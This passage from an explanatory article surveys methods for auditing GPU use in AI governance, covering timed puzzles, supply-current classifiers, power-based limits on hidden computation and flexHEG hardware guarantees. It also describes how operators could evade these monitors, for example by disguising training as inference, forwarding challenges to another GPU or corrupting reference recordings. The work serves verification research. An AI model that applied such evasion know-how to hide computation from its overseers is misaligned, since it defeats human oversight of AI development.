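Monfared and colleagues assume that the operator may have tampered with both the server and the GPU. An outside computer, the challenger, sends puzzles to the GPU and times its answers. A GPU that is also running an AI model answers more slowly than an idle one because the two jobs compete. The method relies on the challenger's own clock and random numbers, and assumes that other kinds of hardware can't easily solve the puzzles as quickly.

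The first puzzle resembles cryptocurrency mining. The challenger sends a fresh random value, the salt, and the GPU looks for an input x for which H(salt || x) falls below a target. It can only try one input after another, so the average number of tries is 1/p, where p is the chance that a given input works. The hash function needs a lot of memory for each try, which keeps the GPU's memory busy as well as its cores.

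The sequential delay function takes the same time however many cores are free. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N:

y = g^(2^T) mod N

Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, and nobody knows a shortcut that works without N's prime factors. The GPU also returns a short proof that lets the challenger check y without repeating the squarings.

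A matrix puzzle directly tests the GPU's tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI. The GPU derives two random-looking matrices A and B from the challenger's value and multiplies them to get C. It repeats this with new matrices until a hash that includes C falls below a target. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, but the challenger can check the answer with far fewer by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time, so it has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five checks used in the experiments.

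The memory-residency test fills much of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator can't compress. At unpredictable times, the challenger sends a nonce, and the GPU has to return a hash that depends on reading the data in a random order. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the reads have to cross PCI Express and the answer arrives late.

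### One round with numbers

For the three puzzles that run continuously, the challenger sets a minimum rate, λ_min, in solutions per second. The GPU passes if its average solve time is no more than 1/λ_min.

For example, a GPU that tries 4,096 inputs a second needs 2 seconds on average to solve a hash puzzle where one input in 8,192 works, so the challenger sets λ_min at 0.5 and the limit at 2 seconds. In one round, the challenger sends a salt and receives an answer 2.3 seconds later. It confirms the answer with a single hash, subtracts 0.1 seconds for the network and records 2.2 seconds.

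If 20 such rounds take 44 seconds, the average is 2.2 seconds and the GPU fails, even if it was doing nothing else. Solve times for this puzzle depend heavily on luck, so a GPU working at exactly the required rate would fail nearly half the time.

In an appendix, Monfared and colleagues give a version of the rule that allows for luck. Leaving network delay aside, it limits the total time for n rounds to

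c / (2λ_min)

where c comes from a standard statistical table, the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. For 20 rounds and a 5% chance of failing an honest GPU, c is 55.8, so the limit is 55.8 seconds and the GPU in the example passes. If a hidden job halved the GPU's speed, 20 rounds would take 80 seconds on average, and the GPU would fail about 93% of the time.

### Results and overhead

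Hash puzzles took longer on the T4, a small older GPU, when a model with 1.1 billion parameters was running, and longer still when the model had 7 billion. Matrix puzzles on the H100 showed the same pattern. The delay function's times varied much less than the hash puzzle's, so it needs fewer samples.

The memory test gave the clearest result. With an H100 and 60 gigabytes of challenge data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory instead of the GPU's. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out of the GPU, and the resulting delay was easy to see.

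Monfared and colleagues also ran each test for ten minutes alongside a language model. The continuous puzzles used more power and memory and slowed the model noticeably. The memory test ran only at random moments, so it used almost no extra power and barely slowed the model. But its data took up three-quarters of the 80 gigabytes on a standard H100, and honest customers would lose that memory too.

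The researchers describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs", and they did not measure error rates. A slow answer also doesn't show whether the other job was training or answering prompts.

The larger problem for an auditor is that the tests can't distinguish one H100 from another. The researchers propose identifying the GPU's model from its characteristic rounding errors, but they acknowledge that an operator could forward a challenge to another GPU of the same model. An undeclared H100 could therefore answer the challenges while the declared one trained a model.

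### Recognising work from the supply current

A probe on the power cable measures a particular GPU's power draw, and the operator's software can't alter its readings. The auditor has to own the probe and keep the operator away from it, which requires access to the building and probably a continuous presence there.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the supply cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier trained on labelled examples distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

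Training stands out from inference mainly because only training includes the optimiser update, the step in which the GPU adjusts the model's weights. This step probably has to wait for memory, so the GPU briefly draws less current.

The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. An extra rule that checks for the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. Disguises that nobody has thought of could still evade this method.

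*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method in which the operator declares which jobs the GPU will run, and the auditor records the GPU's supply current during those jobs. A monitor later flags any current that doesn't resemble the recordings, so the method doesn't require examples of cheating.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 while it was idle, training, or running inference with a small model of 168 million parameters. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features of the signal's shape. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, then scored how unusual each window was compared with the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 95% of a separate set of declared windows scored below it. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed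 it.

On data that Kimpson used while developing the method, the model flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Results from a separate test day are better evidence. That day, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began. For the other 141, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

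### False alarms and bad recordings

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and answered prompts for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms while the GPU was answering prompts, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour.

Even one alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would be too many at scale, because 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour. In April, Ansari noted that no published study had quantified false positives for detecting training from power use. Kimpson has begun to quantify them, but only for a single GPU.

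The method also depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Other mistakes made the monitor miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarms on declared work. A dishonest operator could cause the same kind of silent failure by running training while the auditor makes the recordings.

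The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence that nothing is wrong. Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings and make them over several days, because with recordings from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Auditors should also run known training from time to time to check that the alarm works. Some of these runs need to closely resemble the declared work, because a monitor that detects obvious training can still miss a well-hidden run.

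An alarm means only that the GPU ran something undeclared, which may not be AI, since the monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The method therefore seems better suited to a server that answers prompts with a few fixed models than to a research cluster, where staff would have to declare and record every new experiment. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested one probe on several GPUs at once.

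### Hidden computation that a power meter can't rule out

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how to measure the amount of computing a GPU has done, which is a different problem from recognising training. Every operation uses energy, so a month's electricity use should limit the number of operations a GPU could have done. That limit depends on the energy per operation, which varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On an A100, the energy per operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

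Suppose the operator declares D operations, and the auditor has confirmed by other means that they really ran and in which number format. The meter reading looks honest as long as it doesn't exceed the most that the declared work could have used. If that work actually used less, hidden work could use the difference:

hidden operations ≤ ((r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE) / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, ΔE is the uncertainty about the energy the GPU uses apart from computing, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation can use. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

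For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the researchers measured r_high as 2.19 picojoules and r_low as 1.10. They put r_hidden at 0.51. The worst case occurs when the declared work takes up 42% of the GPU's capacity. The first term then allows hidden work equal to

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the GPU's capacity, and the second adds 0.26, for a total of 1.16. A power meter therefore can't exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the GPU could do in the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast.

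That is an upper limit that assumes every condition favours the operator. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of the GPU's capacity, about the share that the laboratory's training run used in April. The hidden work was simple arithmetic, so the result shows that a meter can miss that many operations, but not that anyone has trained a model this way.

The limit falls if the auditor has more information or can justify further assumptions. Each row of this table adds to the ones above it:

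| What the auditor knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the real AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
| The GPU was active throughout | 0.059 |

The 0.34 figure requires knowing the GPU's clock speed, which no deployed method can verify from outside. Without the clock speed, the limit stays near 1. The lowest figures also depend on what the operator would want to hide. All these results come from A100s and their built-in energy counter. An external meter would also measure the energy used for cooling and power conversion, which would loosen the limit. For now, electrical measurements are much better at recognising training than at counting operations.

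### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Another approach is to add hardware that outsiders can inspect and that reports how a chip is used. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed this as a way to enforce agreements on AI. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure enclosure containing one or more AI chips and a separate guarantee processor, which would monitor the chips and sign statements about their use.

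Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows inspectors that someone has opened it, is enough for checking past use. Enforcing limits on future use requires an enclosure that also disables the chip when someone breaks in. In the design they favour for stronger guarantees, everything entering or leaving the chip passes through an interlock that the guarantee processor can read, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports.

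They describe how such a system could count the operations behind a model trained on many chips:

1. The operator switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. Each interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. Each interlock keeps a count of the operations on its own chip.
3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches a log listing every chip that could have contributed to the data, with a count for each.
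4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already listed, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate with the log. Adding up the entries gives the total.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, giving 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes.

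An operator could still bring in a partly trained model from elsewhere and present it as ordinary data. The interlock would therefore hash incoming data, and an auditor would either vouch for its origin or confirm that it had existed for a set time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs.

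The hardest part is getting an accurate count in step 2. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the chip's performance counters, examining the programs it runs, or estimating from its power use. The counters depend on the chip's maker, and Kimpson and colleagues have since shown how loose a power estimate can be. The guarantee processor could do a stronger check by recomputing a random sample of the chip's results. A Blackwell chip has 192 main processing units, so repeating the work of one would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

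The proposal reduces reliance on NVIDIA, but auditors would still have to trust the new hardware. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be open, so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Changing the processor's rules could require signatures from several parties, such as rival governments. The enclosure has to withstand attacks by the machine's owner while letting out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single B200. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures.

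### What has been built

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. They also described work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of how a model was trained. Those records rely on existing trusted execution environments, so an owner with physical access could attack them with methods like TEE.fail.

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that once a manufacturer started work, chips with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Meeting the target would therefore mean adding the hardware to existing chips, for example by replacing their network cards.

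In an April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D or speculative. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring as currently deployable, and on-chip operation counters and flexHEG as requiring R&D, which means they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms international treaties need most are among the least mature.

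The taxonomy also compares other ways to build a meter into a chip. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip that together would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Adapting the H100's existing counters would be cheapest, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against a determined operator because firmware can access the counters.

Ansari's taxonomy says that GPU confidential computing does not yet support multiple GPUs, but NVIDIA had already shipped modes that protect up to eight in one confidential VM. Ansari's broader point, that such attestation can't yet cover the largest training runs, still holds.

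Other proposals avoid new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts and added to existing data centres. Confidential data would stay in the building, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody had miswired or replaced the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

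### Choosing between the methods

| | Timed challenges | Supply current and power | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Spare computing capacity and memory | The kind of work and, loosely, the amount | Operations and other agreed properties |
| What the auditor must trust | The challenger, and that only a similar GPU could answer in time | The probe, the recordings or examples, and control of the site | The guarantee processor, its makers and the enclosure |
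| What the auditor learns about the workload | Roughly how busy the GPU is | Whether it resembles training or declared work, and possibly more | Only the signed result |
| Hardware tested | T4 and H100 | H200 for current, A100 for energy | A power-measurement prototype |

Measurements of electrical current could reveal more than a laboratory is willing to share. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered a model's design and weights from physical signals. But an auditor may not need so much detail, because Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well with only one sample in 256. A lower sampling rate might therefore protect some of the laboratory's secrets.

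A current probe could also cover the time when a confidential VM is shut down and the meter inside it records nothing. If someone used the GPUs during that time, the probe's readings would show the auditor that they had been busy, and probably that they had been training.
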